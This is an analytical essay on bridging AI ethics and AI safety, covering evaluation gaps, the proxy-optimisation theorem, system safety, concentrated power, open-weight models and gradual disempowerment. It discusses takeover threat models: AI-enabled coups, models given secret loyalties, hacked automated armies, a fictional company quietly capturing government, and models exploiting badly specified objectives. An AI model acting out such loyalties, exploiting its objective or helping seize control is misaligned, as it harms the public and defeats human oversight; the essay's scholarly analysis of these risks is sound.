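In 2023 few evaluations covered the upper two layers. Weidinger and colleagues collected every safety evaluation of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of up to 10 October that year. According to a summary by Google DeepMind (2023), 85.6% were capability tests, 9.1% were studies of human interaction and 5.3% were studies of systemic impact. Coverage was narrow even for popular subjects. Of 83 evaluations of representation harms, such as stereotyping a group or leaving it out, 60 dealt only with text. The team found four evaluations of audio and none of video. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), the version of this work published at the ethics conference AIES, calls the neglect of a system's surroundings a "context gap".

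The shares are rough because the team listed only the evaluations they knew of. They also counted an automated benchmark and a long field study as one evaluation each, although the field study costs far more and may reveal more. But these problems can't fully explain such a large imbalance.

Capability tests cannot easily replace the missing studies. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) points out that current tests are static, assume that all users have the same experience, and often fail to measure what they are supposed to measure. A static test misses harm that builds up over many conversations, such as growing dependence on a chatbot. As an example of a test that measures the wrong thing, Weidinger and colleagues describe one for harmful stereotypes whose word pairs included "Norwegian" and "salmon".

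*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders, and included ten interviews with developers. It scored reports on seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the labour of people who prepare data and moderate content. A report scored 0 on a topic it didn't evaluate and 3 if it gave enough detail for readers to understand the evaluation. Developers' own reporting averaged 0.77, and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64.

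Part of that gap comes from how Reuel and colleagues chose their sources. They included developers' reports because these accompanied a model, and scored them zero on every topic left out, whereas they included outside studies because these evaluated one of the topics. The scores also measure detail, so a thorough description of a poor test could still earn a 3.

The developers' record looks weak even without the comparison. Google had the highest average in a sample of 16 providers, at 1.30 out of 3. Only about 8% of developers' reports covered data and moderation labour. The average score for environmental reporting fell from 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the eleven released in the third quarter of 2025. Developers evidently knew how to report environmental impacts, because they used to do it. One interviewee said the environment had become "a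 touchy subject". Another said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

These numbers aren't an update of the 2023 shares, because Reuel and colleagues deliberately left out effects on people and society, which depend on how someone deploys a model. They also left out biosecurity. Most of their seven topics belong to the capability layer, where coverage was expected to be best. So developers report little even about ethics topics they could evaluate without a field study. Outsiders can test a model for bias, but they can't find out what its data workers earned unless the developer discloses it or gives an independent auditor access.

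### The wider sociotechnical case

Layered evaluation is one version of a broader position that Seth Lazar of the Australian National University and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, set out in *Science*. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), they noted that large companies were reportedly investing in technical safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products. Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on large general-purpose models. Lazar and Nelson thought the prevailing technical agenda could not answer the critical questions, and that only a sociotechnical approach could limit both the current and the potential dangers of advanced AI. Such an approach places the risks of a technical system within the larger social systems it belongs to, as Lazar explains in *Advocating for Sociotechnical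 AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*.

Some safety researchers agree. In *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, posted on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for safety research, Critch (2024) says that no technical field, including technical alignment, is so certain to help humanity that its researchers can ignore corporate ethics and geopolitics. For instance, a method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully also helps an operator whose instructions are malicious.

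Lazar helped organise a two-day workshop at Stanford in November 2023 that brought the AI ethics and AI safety communities together. *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024), the report on the event, describes a recurring concern with inclusion. Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at UCLA, portrayed AI safety as a close community with its own forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions, and with strong ties to effective altruism. These help the community organise and spread its findings quickly, but its members' similar backgrounds may also exclude others from the discussion.

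One project at the workshop combined a safety technique with the ethics community's participatory methods. Anthropic trains models with a written list of principles, which its own researchers had previously drafted. Deep Ganguli presented an experiment in which about 1,000 people, a representative sample of Americans, voted on principles and proposed new ones. The company then trained one model on the public's list and another on its own. The two performed equally well, but the model trained on the public's list showed slightly less bias on a standard test. Participants asked whether keeping only principles with broad support would favour majority opinion, and Ganguli welcomed the criticism.

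### A safety theorem about excluded groups

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at MIT, gave the workshop a more surprising argument for inclusion, based on a theorem from technical AI safety. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) imagine a person who cares about several features of the world but can include only some of them in a machine's objective, which is therefore a proxy for what the person wants. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the machine can improve one feature only by sacrificing another. As it keeps improving the proxy, it sacrifices the features that the proxy omits. Under certain conditions, there is no limit to how badly off the person can end up.

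At Stanford, Hadfield-Menell kept the same mathematics but used the features to represent the interests of different people. Under this interpretation, if the objective omits one group's interests, that group eventually ends up worse off than it was at the start, rather than just missing out on the benefits.

A small example, adapted from the philosopher Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, shows how this happens. Suppose a video service scores how well it serves each of two groups of users, A and B. (Neth's example uses happiness and beauty instead of two groups.) Each extra point doubles the resources required, so a score of 3 takes 8 units and a score of 4 takes 16. The service has 20 units to spend, so the scores must satisfy 2^A + 2^B ≤ 20. The service's objective includes only group A's score.

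| Stage | Group A | Group B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| A receives the unused resources | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| B falls to 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| B falls to −10 | 4.32 | −10 | −5.68 |

At first nobody loses, because the service has four units to spare. After that, each gain for A takes something away from B. In the last stage, B loses ten points so that A can gain 0.07. Anyone who cared about both groups would have stopped long before, but the objective includes no penalty for continuing.

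The full theorem requires that B's score can fall far enough. Neth points out that a floor can prevent the worst result. If no score can go below 0, the process ends at the third stage. If both groups had started at 2, their combined score would have risen from 4 to 4.25, so the service would have done some good overall. This objection matters less for Hadfield-Menell's version than for the original, because group B has still gone from 2 to 0 and the higher total doesn't help the people in it.

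The example also assumes that the two scores are independent, so the service can neglect B without making things worse for A. Workshop participants noted that the conclusion might not hold otherwise. Suppose A's members mostly watch videos that B's members make, so that A's score can never be more than one point above B's. The process then stops at about 3.7 for A and 2.7 for B. Group B loses a little, and the sum is higher than at the start. Real groups share cities, workplaces and families, so complete independence is an extreme case. The argument is strongest for people whose welfare has little effect on anyone the designers measure, and designers may well be most likely to overlook these people.

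It is uncertain how far the theorem applies to actual products, because it describes what happens if optimisation continues indefinitely and doesn't show how soon the harm would begin. NeurIPS accepted the paper, but the conference's published assessment, *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), recorded a concern about whether the results applied to current real-world settings. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical case that supports the general worry about proxies. Developers of a model for allocating care used patients' past healthcare costs as a proxy for how ill they were. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The mechanism differs from the theorem's, because the proxy measured Black patients' needs badly from the start and no process was draining resources from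 them step by step.

Valenzuela and Harding treat the theorem as a reason to broaden the AI safety community. But the theorem only supports including everyone's interests in the objective, which a small group of insiders could in principle do. Broadening the community follows only if we also assume that people from an omitted group would notice things that insiders miss. The medical case makes this plausible, because the developers were explicitly worried about bias and still chose a biased proxy.

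Including everyone's interests may not be enough either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the 2021 model to objectives that include every feature people care about, and finds conditions under which optimising them can still end in catastrophe. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose either to stop the machine from affecting omitted features or to revise its objective regularly. Neth replies that both remedies are hard to apply to features nobody can measure. For the video service, somebody would have to keep checking how group B was doing. That work belongs to the human interaction and systemic impact layers, so the theorem gives safety researchers their own reason to want field studies.

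### The objection from system safety

Some system-safety researchers think that adding context to a model-centred field doesn't go far enough. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a response to the International AI Safety Report, Dobbe (2025) argues that safety is a property of a whole system, including its users, rules and surroundings, so a model cannot be safe in isolation. The report is a survey of general-purpose AI by 96 experts. Dobbe accuses technical researchers of confusing safety with reliability. A face-recognition system can work perfectly and still help officials marginalise a minority. Weather models used in aviation can be wrong without endangering anyone, because pilots receive live measurements and know how to respond to sudden changes. Dobbe calls "Safe General-Purpose AI" an oxymoron because safety requirements come from a particular context of use.

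Weidinger and colleagues share much of this view and cite the same engineer, Leveson, but their layered evaluation starts with an existing model and adds context. Dobbe would start with the context, such as a hospital ward, decide which harms the ward has to prevent, and work back to what any software there must do. He might conclude that the ward should use something simpler than a general-purpose model. In his view, evaluators who consider social factors after the model is finished are too late to influence its design.

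Model tests are still useful. Kroll and colleagues, who largely agree with Dobbe, call tests of components necessary for responsible design but deny that these establish safety. Some capabilities are also dangerous in so many settings that it makes sense to test for them first. If a model gave novices working instructions for a pathogen, nobody would need to study its use in each hospital ward before restricting it. Dobbe could rightly answer that this too is a judgement about a whole system, one that includes laboratories and terrorists, but that would make little difference to what evaluators did next.

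Dobbe's method is also hard to apply to open-ended products. At Stanford, Shalaleh Rismani presented System Theoretic Process Analysis, a technique from system safety in which analysts list the losses they want to prevent, map who controls what, and look for actions that could lead to a loss. The technique assumes the analysts know which losses matter and have some control over the system. Analysts may not know which losses matter for a chatbot that people use for almost anything. Rismani also thought a security framework usually suits deliberate harm better, and deliberate harm includes much of what worries people about biology.

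*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) draws lessons from transport, aerospace and pharmaceuticals. One is that evaluators have to refine their measures over time. In aviation, they have often done so after a crash, and Kroll and colleagues quote the industry saying "checklists are written in blood". Safety researchers worry about disasters that nobody would be able to learn from in this way.

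Kroll and colleagues have a good partial answer. They argue that many famous disasters did not surprise the people involved. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, some people at NASA and its contractors knew that the rubber seals could fail in the cold, but the organisation didn't act on the warning. Investigators don't have to wait for an accident to look for constant time pressure, unwelcome news that never reaches managers, and rewards for ignoring risk. They could do this as easily at a laboratory building advanced AI as at a hospital using a risk score. Such checks may be the most useful thing system safety can offer both communities.

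Kroll and colleagues, however, reject questions about risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself or from hypothetical future inventions, particularly when such questions draw attention away from existing systems. An AI safety researcher who studies loss of control would have to give up much of their subject to accept this approach. Weidinger and colleagues don't require this, which makes their framework the better candidate for common ground.

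### Who owns the word "safety"

The term "sociotechnical safety" has several meanings. Weidinger and colleagues use it for a way of evaluating systems, Dobbe for an engineering discipline, and several speakers at Stanford for a demand that affected people take part in decisions. The *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* extends it to reducing risks from a potential superintelligence. People can easily endorse a term this broad without agreeing on anything. The layers help a little because anyone using them has to name a harm, a layer and a measurement, but they don't settle which results should count as success. When Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech proposed at the workshop that AI should conform to a community's norms instead of to encoded values, the audience asked who would determine the norms.

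A different complaint is that "safety" is one community's word, and that widening it lets that community absorb the other. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want the wider meaning because they think a field's boundaries affect what researchers read, whom they work with and whom governments consult as experts. They argue that, under their broad definition, people who study bias and privacy belong in political discussions of AI safety alongside people who study catastrophes, and that everyone should judge projects on their merits. Unlike Dobbe, who also wants a broader field, they object to treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering.

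A practical argument supports the same conclusion. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, which draws on a review of 383 peer-reviewed papers, warns that a narrow focus on extinction sidelines engineers who are already fixing unreliable systems. It also warns that this focus may persuade the public that safeguards matter only in extreme situations.

Some critics argue, however, that a broad definition of AI safety can leave the old priorities in place. In November 2023 Kamala Harris, then vice-president of the United States, defined AI safety to include threats to individuals and communities as well as to humanity. Many people applauded, but Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, objected that the speech still anchored policy to the idea of "safe AI". Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* gives the example of limits on advanced chips. Describing them as a safety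 measure against China hides the political choice behind them, even though rising tension with China may itself add to existential risk.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's appeal to merit doesn't fully answer this objection, because the two communities disagree about what gives a project merit. A funder could adopt the broad definition, score every proposal by the number of lives at stake, and still reject most fairness research. AI ethics could also absorb AI safety, as would happen if safety researchers had to accept Kroll and colleagues' terms.

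The word "safety" also fits some grievances poorly. A family that the welfare formula rejected may want the office to reverse the decision and give them a say in whether it uses a formula at all. Calling their case a safety problem might attract engineers who can lower the error rate, but the office would still decide who gets to appeal.

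## Concentrated power and structural harm as the shared source

Another proposal for uniting the two communities is to examine who controls AI systems and who can stop them, as with the welfare office's control over appeals.

People who make this proposal often combine two arguments. The common-cause argument is that present injustices and possible catastrophes both come from concentrated power, meaning that a few firms, states or individuals control AI and, through it, other people. The accumulation argument is that present harms can build up into a catastrophe. It relies more on structural harm, which arises from institutions, incentives and many interacting systems together rather than from a single faulty system. Either argument could be right without the other. One reckless company might cause both biased policing and a disaster without the first leading to the second, and a society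 might decline through many small harms without any company dominating it.

### One cause for two kinds of harm

In 2023 the common-cause argument circulated among effective altruists in roughly this form:

1. AI harms nobody until people decide to build it, deploy it and give it power.
2. A few companies make most of these decisions, and the people who bear the risks have little say.
3. Because nobody holds the companies to account, they can be reckless, whether their systems are crude or close to superhuman.
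4. Both communities therefore face the same opponents and should want the same things: less hype, more public scrutiny, and a slowdown or halt in research on the most powerful systems.

The third step is meant to get around the disagreement about where AI is heading. If language models are crude text predictors, talk of superintelligence helps companies attract money and excuse the damage their products do. If superhuman AI is close, the same companies are risking everyone's lives. Both cases give a reason to restrain the companies, even for someone who can't tell which is true.

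Proponents also deny that advanced AI is inevitable. Fairly small coalitions have held back research on solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight), and several regions have restricted genetically modified crops. These cases show that societies can refuse a technology, although neither offered governments the military advantages they expect from AI.

The AI Now Institute, which studies the AI industry's effects on society, makes a related argument that draws more on economics. Its executive director, Amba Kak, spoke to government leaders and company executives at the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. She argued that the pursuit of ever larger models increases demand for resources that few companies control (*Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, 2023). Nvidia had a near monopoly on the chips, Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominated cloud computing, and large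 technology companies owned valuable datasets. These companies had grown rich by tracking their users while regulators delayed.

Kak said this concentration deepened inequality, weakened democracy and created single points of failure in the financial system. She did not say it created a risk of extinction. She wanted competition rules, laws with real penalties in place of voluntary promises about testing, and more representatives of the public in the discussions. Ethics researchers can accept all of this easily because it does not require a belief in superintelligence. But it does less to connect ethics with AI safety, because regulators could break up every dominant company and still leave a dozen smaller ones racing to build a system that nobody can control.

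### From reckless companies to AI-enabled coups

Power could concentrate in states as well as companies. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) distinguishes corporate concentration, which grows through advantages in data and computing power, from state concentration, which grows through surveillance and automated government. Safety researchers have gone on to study how a small group might take control of a country.

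80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, ranks extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems, meaning that a handful of people make all the important decisions about the future. Its *Extreme power concentration* recommends work on coups carried out with AI by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation.

The danger is that a small group with enough capable AI systems might no longer need other people's help. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and anyone planning something on that scale has had to persuade a workforce to take part. A coup also needs cooperation, or at least inaction. In 1967, 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, but small forces like this succeed only if the rest of the army stays out.

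80,000 Hours describes three ways to gain control of an automated army. A government could train military systems to obey the head of state instead of the law. A developer could give its models a secret loyalty, which might pass to later models that the army uses. Or a country or company far ahead in hacking could take over the systems after deployment.

Most of the guide's illustrative scenario involves no violence. In 2029 a fictional company, Apex AI, automates AI research. The US government, afraid of losing to China, puts all American AI development under a council on which Apex holds three of the nine seats. Apex also supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. When the president proposes blocking Apex's merger with a rival, the council's models predict economic collapse. When ordinary people ask their own AI advisers, mostly built by the two merging companies, these also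 defend the merger. By 2035 the executives could seize power openly but don't need to.

Apex's systems do what the company wants throughout the scenario. This is the main change from the 2023 argument, which was largely about companies being careless with a dangerous technology. Critch's point about malicious operators applies here because more obedient systems would make the scenario easier to carry out.

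A small lead might also become a large one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that if growth is faster than exponential, a leader's proportional advantage increases even when everyone follows the same path. If two countries grow at a steady 3% a year and one is a year behind, the leader is always 3% larger. Suppose instead that each economy's size is 1 divided by the number of years it has left before some date. When the leader has ten years left and the follower has eleven, the leader is 10% larger. When the leader has one year left, it is twice as large, and with about five weeks left it is eleven times as large. No real economy could follow that curve to the end, and the follower might catch up by copying the leader's technology. But the calculation explains why a few months' lead worries people who expect AI to speed up its own development.

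The proposed remedies changed along with the scenario. The 2023 argument favoured stopping the most dangerous research and building public opposition to the companies. 80,000 Hours suggests measures that would allow advanced AI to continue with more people able to check it. These include checking models for secret loyalties, training them to follow the law, protecting whistleblowers, and giving trusted bodies such as Congress access to the best systems. It advises most people just to keep the risk in mind for now, because publicity could give ambitious people ideas or set off a scramble for power.

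It also warns that more government oversight of companies could make it easier for officials to stage a coup. AI Now, by contrast, wants public authorities to restrain the companies. So people who agree that power over AI is too concentrated can still disagree about whom to trust with it.

The two accounts also differ on what counts as the problem. 80,000 Hours calls today's inequality a problem in its own right, but leaves it mostly to the many people who already work on it. As of September 2025 it knew of only a few dozen people working on the extreme, AI-driven kind, which is a sensible reason to recruit more. An ethics researcher could reply that extreme concentration of power would probably begin as ordinary concentration, so the many people working on the ordinary kind may already be working on the extreme kind.

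### Would different owners remove the danger?

If unaccountable control causes both kinds of harm, then making control accountable should reduce both. To test this, suppose a parliament took a leading AI laboratory into public ownership, published its accounts and made its managers answer to voters. The laboratory could refuse to sell surveillance tools and delay a product without upsetting shareholders. But its engineers would still have to specify what they wanted from a system, and a model can exploit a badly written objective whoever owns the laboratory. The change of ownership also wouldn't give them a method for controlling a superhuman system if nobody had one.

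Public ownership would remove commercial reasons to hurry. But governments have rivals too, and 80,000 Hours warns that conflict between great powers could lead armies to deploy AI before it is ready. Accountable ownership could make negligence less likely, but it would leave the technical problem of controlling AI unsolved.

Spreading control more widely could make that problem worse. Suppose each developer of a very powerful system has a 1% chance of catastrophically losing control of it. With twenty developers whose failures are independent, the chance that at least one fails is about 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰). These numbers are invented, and a sole developer might not have the same chance of failure as each of the twenty. It might be more careful because it has no competitors, or less careful because nobody can check its work. Twenty developers might also build weaker systems and help one another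 contain a failure. Still, distributing control does not by itself protect against a serious mistake, and it creates more opportunities for one.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly concludes that neither concentrated nor widespread access is automatically safe. Anyone who predicts catastrophe from concentration alone still has to explain how influence turns harmful and why the available means of correction fail.

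That missing explanation matters because the number of people in control doesn't determine how accountable they are. The welfare office belongs to the public, yet the family has nowhere to appeal. A national medicines regulator has great power over an industry, but companies can challenge its decisions in court and legislators can change its rules. The common-cause argument is more convincing as a claim about unaccountable power than about concentrated power.

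Limiting dangerous models can require some concentration of power, but how much depends on the method. If a government licenses three companies to hold a dangerous capability and forbids it to everyone else, those companies gain an advantage. If the government bans anyone from developing it, no company gains that advantage. A ban would still concentrate enforcement power, because somebody would need the authority to inspect data centres and punish violations, both at home and in other countries.

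80,000 Hours acknowledges that concentrated power might reduce other dangers. A sole developer would have no competitor to beat and so less reason to neglect safety, and fewer people would have access to a model that could help make a biological weapon. But regulation and international agreements could reduce the same dangers, it argues, and a contest to become the sole developer could itself make developers rush. It considers the net effect unclear. Some measures avoid the trade-off, such as audits that check whether a person or an AI system has tampered with a model's goals.

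### The dispute over open-weight models

Open-weight models are the hardest case for the common-cause argument. A model's weights are the numbers it learned during training. If the developer publishes them, anyone with suitable hardware can run, copy and change the model, and the developer can't undo the release. This gives people who fear domination by a few companies a reason to welcome publication, and people who fear the spread of dangerous capabilities a reason to oppose it.

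In late September 2026 Anthropic, whose own models are closed, argued that an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai created a major risk of cyberattacks. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, presents the wider dispute as one between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Nvidia's, Jensen Huang, who wants the United States to develop more open models. Both companies have money at stake, since Anthropic competes with models that people can download and Nvidia sells the chips that run them.

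Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, considers preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) reports that three providers account for roughly 88% of American businesses' use of AI through APIs, the connections that let a company's software call a model run by somebody else. A business that relies on one of these providers can lose access or face a higher price, and having its own copy of a model avoids that dependence. The dependence is real, although an employee of Reflection, an AI company, wrote the article, and the figure covers only API use in the United States.

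Those who favour restrictions point out that a closed provider can screen requests and shut down accounts. Neither safeguard works on a downloaded copy, and researchers have found it surprisingly easy to retrain a safe open model to comply with harmful requests. The best closed models are more capable, but the gap is small. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 estimate that leading open models were four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. If that gap persists, a capability that a closed provider guards today could be available without safeguards within a year.

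Supporters of open models reply, with good reason, that the most capable systems are closed. Some people who take the extreme risks seriously make the same argument. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, danielms (2026) argues that the urgent danger is AI that improves itself until nobody can contain it. In danielms's view, today's open models are not capable enough to start that process, and only the leading companies have the computing power for it. danielms therefore calls for a halt to frontier development and says this does not require a ban on open weights. danielms works for a company that serves open models, but that does not affect whether the argument is sound.

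An American ban would also miss many of the models because it would mainly bind American developers. Hedlin notes that most of the capable models are Chinese and wants the United States to develop safer alternatives. China's own policy could change. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that when Xi Jinping encouraged open source in July, he also called for security and controllability.

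This reply is strong on loss of control but weaker on misuse, because a model doesn't have to improve itself to help someone break into a hospital's computers. Supporters of restrictions can also answer the argument about power, because publishing weights spreads less power than it appears to. A business can adapt a model it has downloaded, but few companies can afford to train the next one, and serving millions of people still requires data centres full of chips. Open weights remove neither of these bottlenecks, both of which Kak listed in 2023. Publication is also irreversible, whereas a government can relax a restriction that proves unnecessary.

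Someone could therefore accept every step of the common-cause argument and still not know whether to publish a model's weights. A developer might compromise by delaying publication until defenders had fixed the weaknesses the model could find. But somebody would have to decide when to end the delay, and the two sides would disagree about whether to give that power to the developer, a regulator or somebody else.

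### How small harms could add up

The accumulation argument doesn't require the harms to have a common cause. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) sets out the fullest version and presents it as a way to reconcile the two communities. The paper contrasts two hypotheses about existential risk, which means the risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity could never recover.

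Under the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe is abrupt. A superintelligent system pursues a goal that conflicts with human survival, gains control of computing, factories and energy, and grows stronger with each gain. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many AI systems cause smaller disruptions that interact and weaken society over time. Eventually, an event that a stronger society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares the process to climate change, in which emissions that each seem minor add up to serious harm.

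Invented numbers make the difference easier to see. Suppose a society's resilience starts at 100 and it can survive any shock smaller than its current resilience. A shock of 60 does no lasting damage. Now suppose that manipulation, surveillance and job losses remove 10 points each year, and that courts, journalists and new laws restore 4. After seven years resilience is down to 58, and the same shock causes collapse. If those institutions restored all 10 points, resilience would stay at 100 however long the harms continued. So the argument has to include a reason to think that damage will outpace repair, as well as a list of harms.

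Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. Fake images and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Household devices are insecure, governments monitor their citizens, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash and riots begin. People no longer trust official information, so governments struggle to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

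The scenario shows how harms that interest ethics researchers could make a disaster harder to survive, but not that those harms would be enough on their own. An enormous attack triggers the disaster, and the background includes engineered pathogens, so much of the danger comes from misuse that safety researchers already study.

The last step, from collapse to permanent collapse, is the least certain. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations fell without humanity dying out or losing the ability to recover. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread around the world, but most of the disrupted systems recovered, so it does little to show that a collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that the hypothesis needs testing with computer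 simulations and calls for better ways to measure how harms combine.

Her governance proposals also bear on concentration. She thinks decisive risks need central control, similar to the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons, while accumulative risks need many separate bodies that monitor their own sectors and share their findings. A government could do both, with one authority for the most advanced systems and a network of monitors for everything else.

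### A government that no longer needs its citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes another slow route to catastrophe, which needs neither a triggering shock nor a collapse. The economy could boom and public services could improve while people lost the ability to influence either. Chan and colleagues had already worried that organisations would hand over one decision after another to agents. Kulveit and colleagues explain why institutions might stop serving people.

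The central idea is that institutions treat people reasonably well partly because they depend on them. Citizens influence a government explicitly, by voting, and implicitly, because the government needs their work, taxes and obedience. AI could remove the implicit influence even if voting rights stayed the same.

Suppose, for example, that a government gets 90 of every 100 units of tax revenue from people's work. Closing the public schools would save it 10 units a year but would eventually reduce earnings by a fifth, which would cost it 18. Even a selfish government would keep the schools open. Now suppose AI has replaced most workers, so that taxes on AI profits supply 90 units and human work supplies 10. Closing the schools would still save 10 units but would cost only 2. Voters may object as strongly as before, but the government would no longer have a financial reason to keep the schools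 open.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that depend on oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens. The comparison is useful but inconclusive. Norway earns a great deal from oil and remains a democracy, probably because its democratic institutions were already strong when it found it.

The government would also depend less on its officials and soldiers. It has good reasons to automate their work, since AI is cheaper and faster and rival states are doing the same. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how human deliberation comes to look like an expensive delay once an institution's AI can allocate resources quickly. Officials then delegate more, lose the skills they no longer practise, and eventually can't challenge the system's decisions.

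Automating the army and police removes another check. Human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government has to avoid alienating the people it recruits them from. Automated forces need not impose either limit, and better surveillance could let the government stop a protest before it began. AI systems might also draft and interpret the laws, and citizens who wanted to understand their rights would have to ask another AI system. Elections could continue but have less and less effect on what the government did.

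In the milder outcome, people live comfortably but have little influence. In the worst, the government treats them as an inconvenience and they can no longer secure what they need to live. Kulveit and colleagues consider even the milder outcome, if permanent, a vast waste of human potential.

Kulveit and colleagues point out that if the government responded to mass unemployment by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, this could shift the problem instead of solving it. People would regain their spending power but would rely for it on a government that no longer depended on them, so the economy would serve them only as long as the government did.

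This account doesn't require a coup or a villain. That makes it a clear case of structural harm but a poor fit for the common-cause argument, which depends on identifiable people to hold responsible. The two scenarios can still overlap. 80,000 Hours observes that the forces that might disempower all humans could also disempower nearly all of them and leave a few in charge.

The early stages could already be visible in ordinary AI use. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that before people compete with autonomous AI, they will compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their work reflects human values less faithfully, more and more of the economy and culture could drift away from what people want, even while people still take part in both.

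### Will people resist?

The main weakness of both slow scenarios is that the public does very little in them. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Jedlička argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe feedback that makes each problem worse but leave out feedback that could slow it down. He considers both accounts technologically deterministic, with people as onlookers.

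Jedlička names several mechanisms that could change the path. People act on what they believe is happening, and a rumour can make a bank fail by leading depositors to withdraw their money. A widespread belief that AI will take everyone's job could therefore cause a political crisis before AI takes many jobs. People also organise, as English textile workers did when they broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and as Hollywood writers did when they went on strike in 2023 for rules on the use of AI. AI's role will also differ between countries because of the European Union's regulations and employment protections, China's party control and the lighter American approach. Some people will become attached to AI companions while others resent being told what to do by a machine, and the two groups might become political opponents.

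He calls one possible result a "social singularity", a sudden change in society caused by the expectation of superhuman AI. It could happen before such AI exists and might prevent anyone from building it. He thinks futures with conflict, reversals and large differences between countries are more likely than a smooth decline.

The criticism is fair about emphasis but slightly overstated. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulating risk includes partial recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss regulation, progressive taxes on AI revenue and cultural resistance to excessive automation. They also address why people wouldn't notice the problem and coordinate, arguing that companies will use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Jedlička is right that this argument needs more support from the history of social conflict.

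His examples also show that resistance is most likely to work while employers still need the people resisting. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived. The writers had a strong position because the studios still needed them. Automation weakens that leverage, so a strike that would succeed this year might fail once an employer can replace every striker. The possibility of resistance is therefore a good reason to doubt that gradual disempowerment will go smoothly, but a weaker reason to think people will stop it in time.

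The mechanism survives the criticism, because a government that depends less on its citizens still has less reason to serve them, whether or not they protest. Jedlička allows that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them, and that failed resistance could strengthen those already in power. He also warns against assuming that societies will always correct themselves just because they often have before. His critique most weakens the claim that people would lose influence uniformly across the world. If some countries protect their citizens' influence, others can learn from them, although Kulveit and colleagues fear that the countries that automate most will also become the most powerful.

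### Harms that each argument leaves out

The common-cause argument traces the two communities' concerns to a shared source, which gives both a reason to examine who controls AI. It works best where a company or government could have prevented a harm but nobody could force it to. It is little help with an uncontrollable system built by a careful public laboratory, or with an individual who launches an attack using a downloaded model. It also misses harm from many small organisations. If hundreds of clinics and landlords each use slightly biased software, no dominant actor is responsible. Some injustices also have public approval. A majority might vote for face recognition that targets an unpopular minority, and the officials who ran it would be fully accountable to that majority.

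The accumulation argument gives safety researchers a reason to study present harms and ethics researchers a reason to consider where those harms might lead. It doesn't cover a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, which Kasirzadeh treats as a separate hypothesis that needs its own precautions. It also gives little weight to injustices that a society can absorb indefinitely. Kasirzadeh notes that not every social risk has existential implications, and her 2040 scenario leaves out the environmental harms that she lists among AI's social risks.

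A country could mistreat a small group for generations without becoming more likely to collapse. On the accumulation argument, the welfare family's case becomes a priority only if many such rejections erode trust in government or make the next crisis worse. Most ethics researchers would say the family deserves an appeal even if the country is stable.

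## Shared accountability and audits without agreement on reasons

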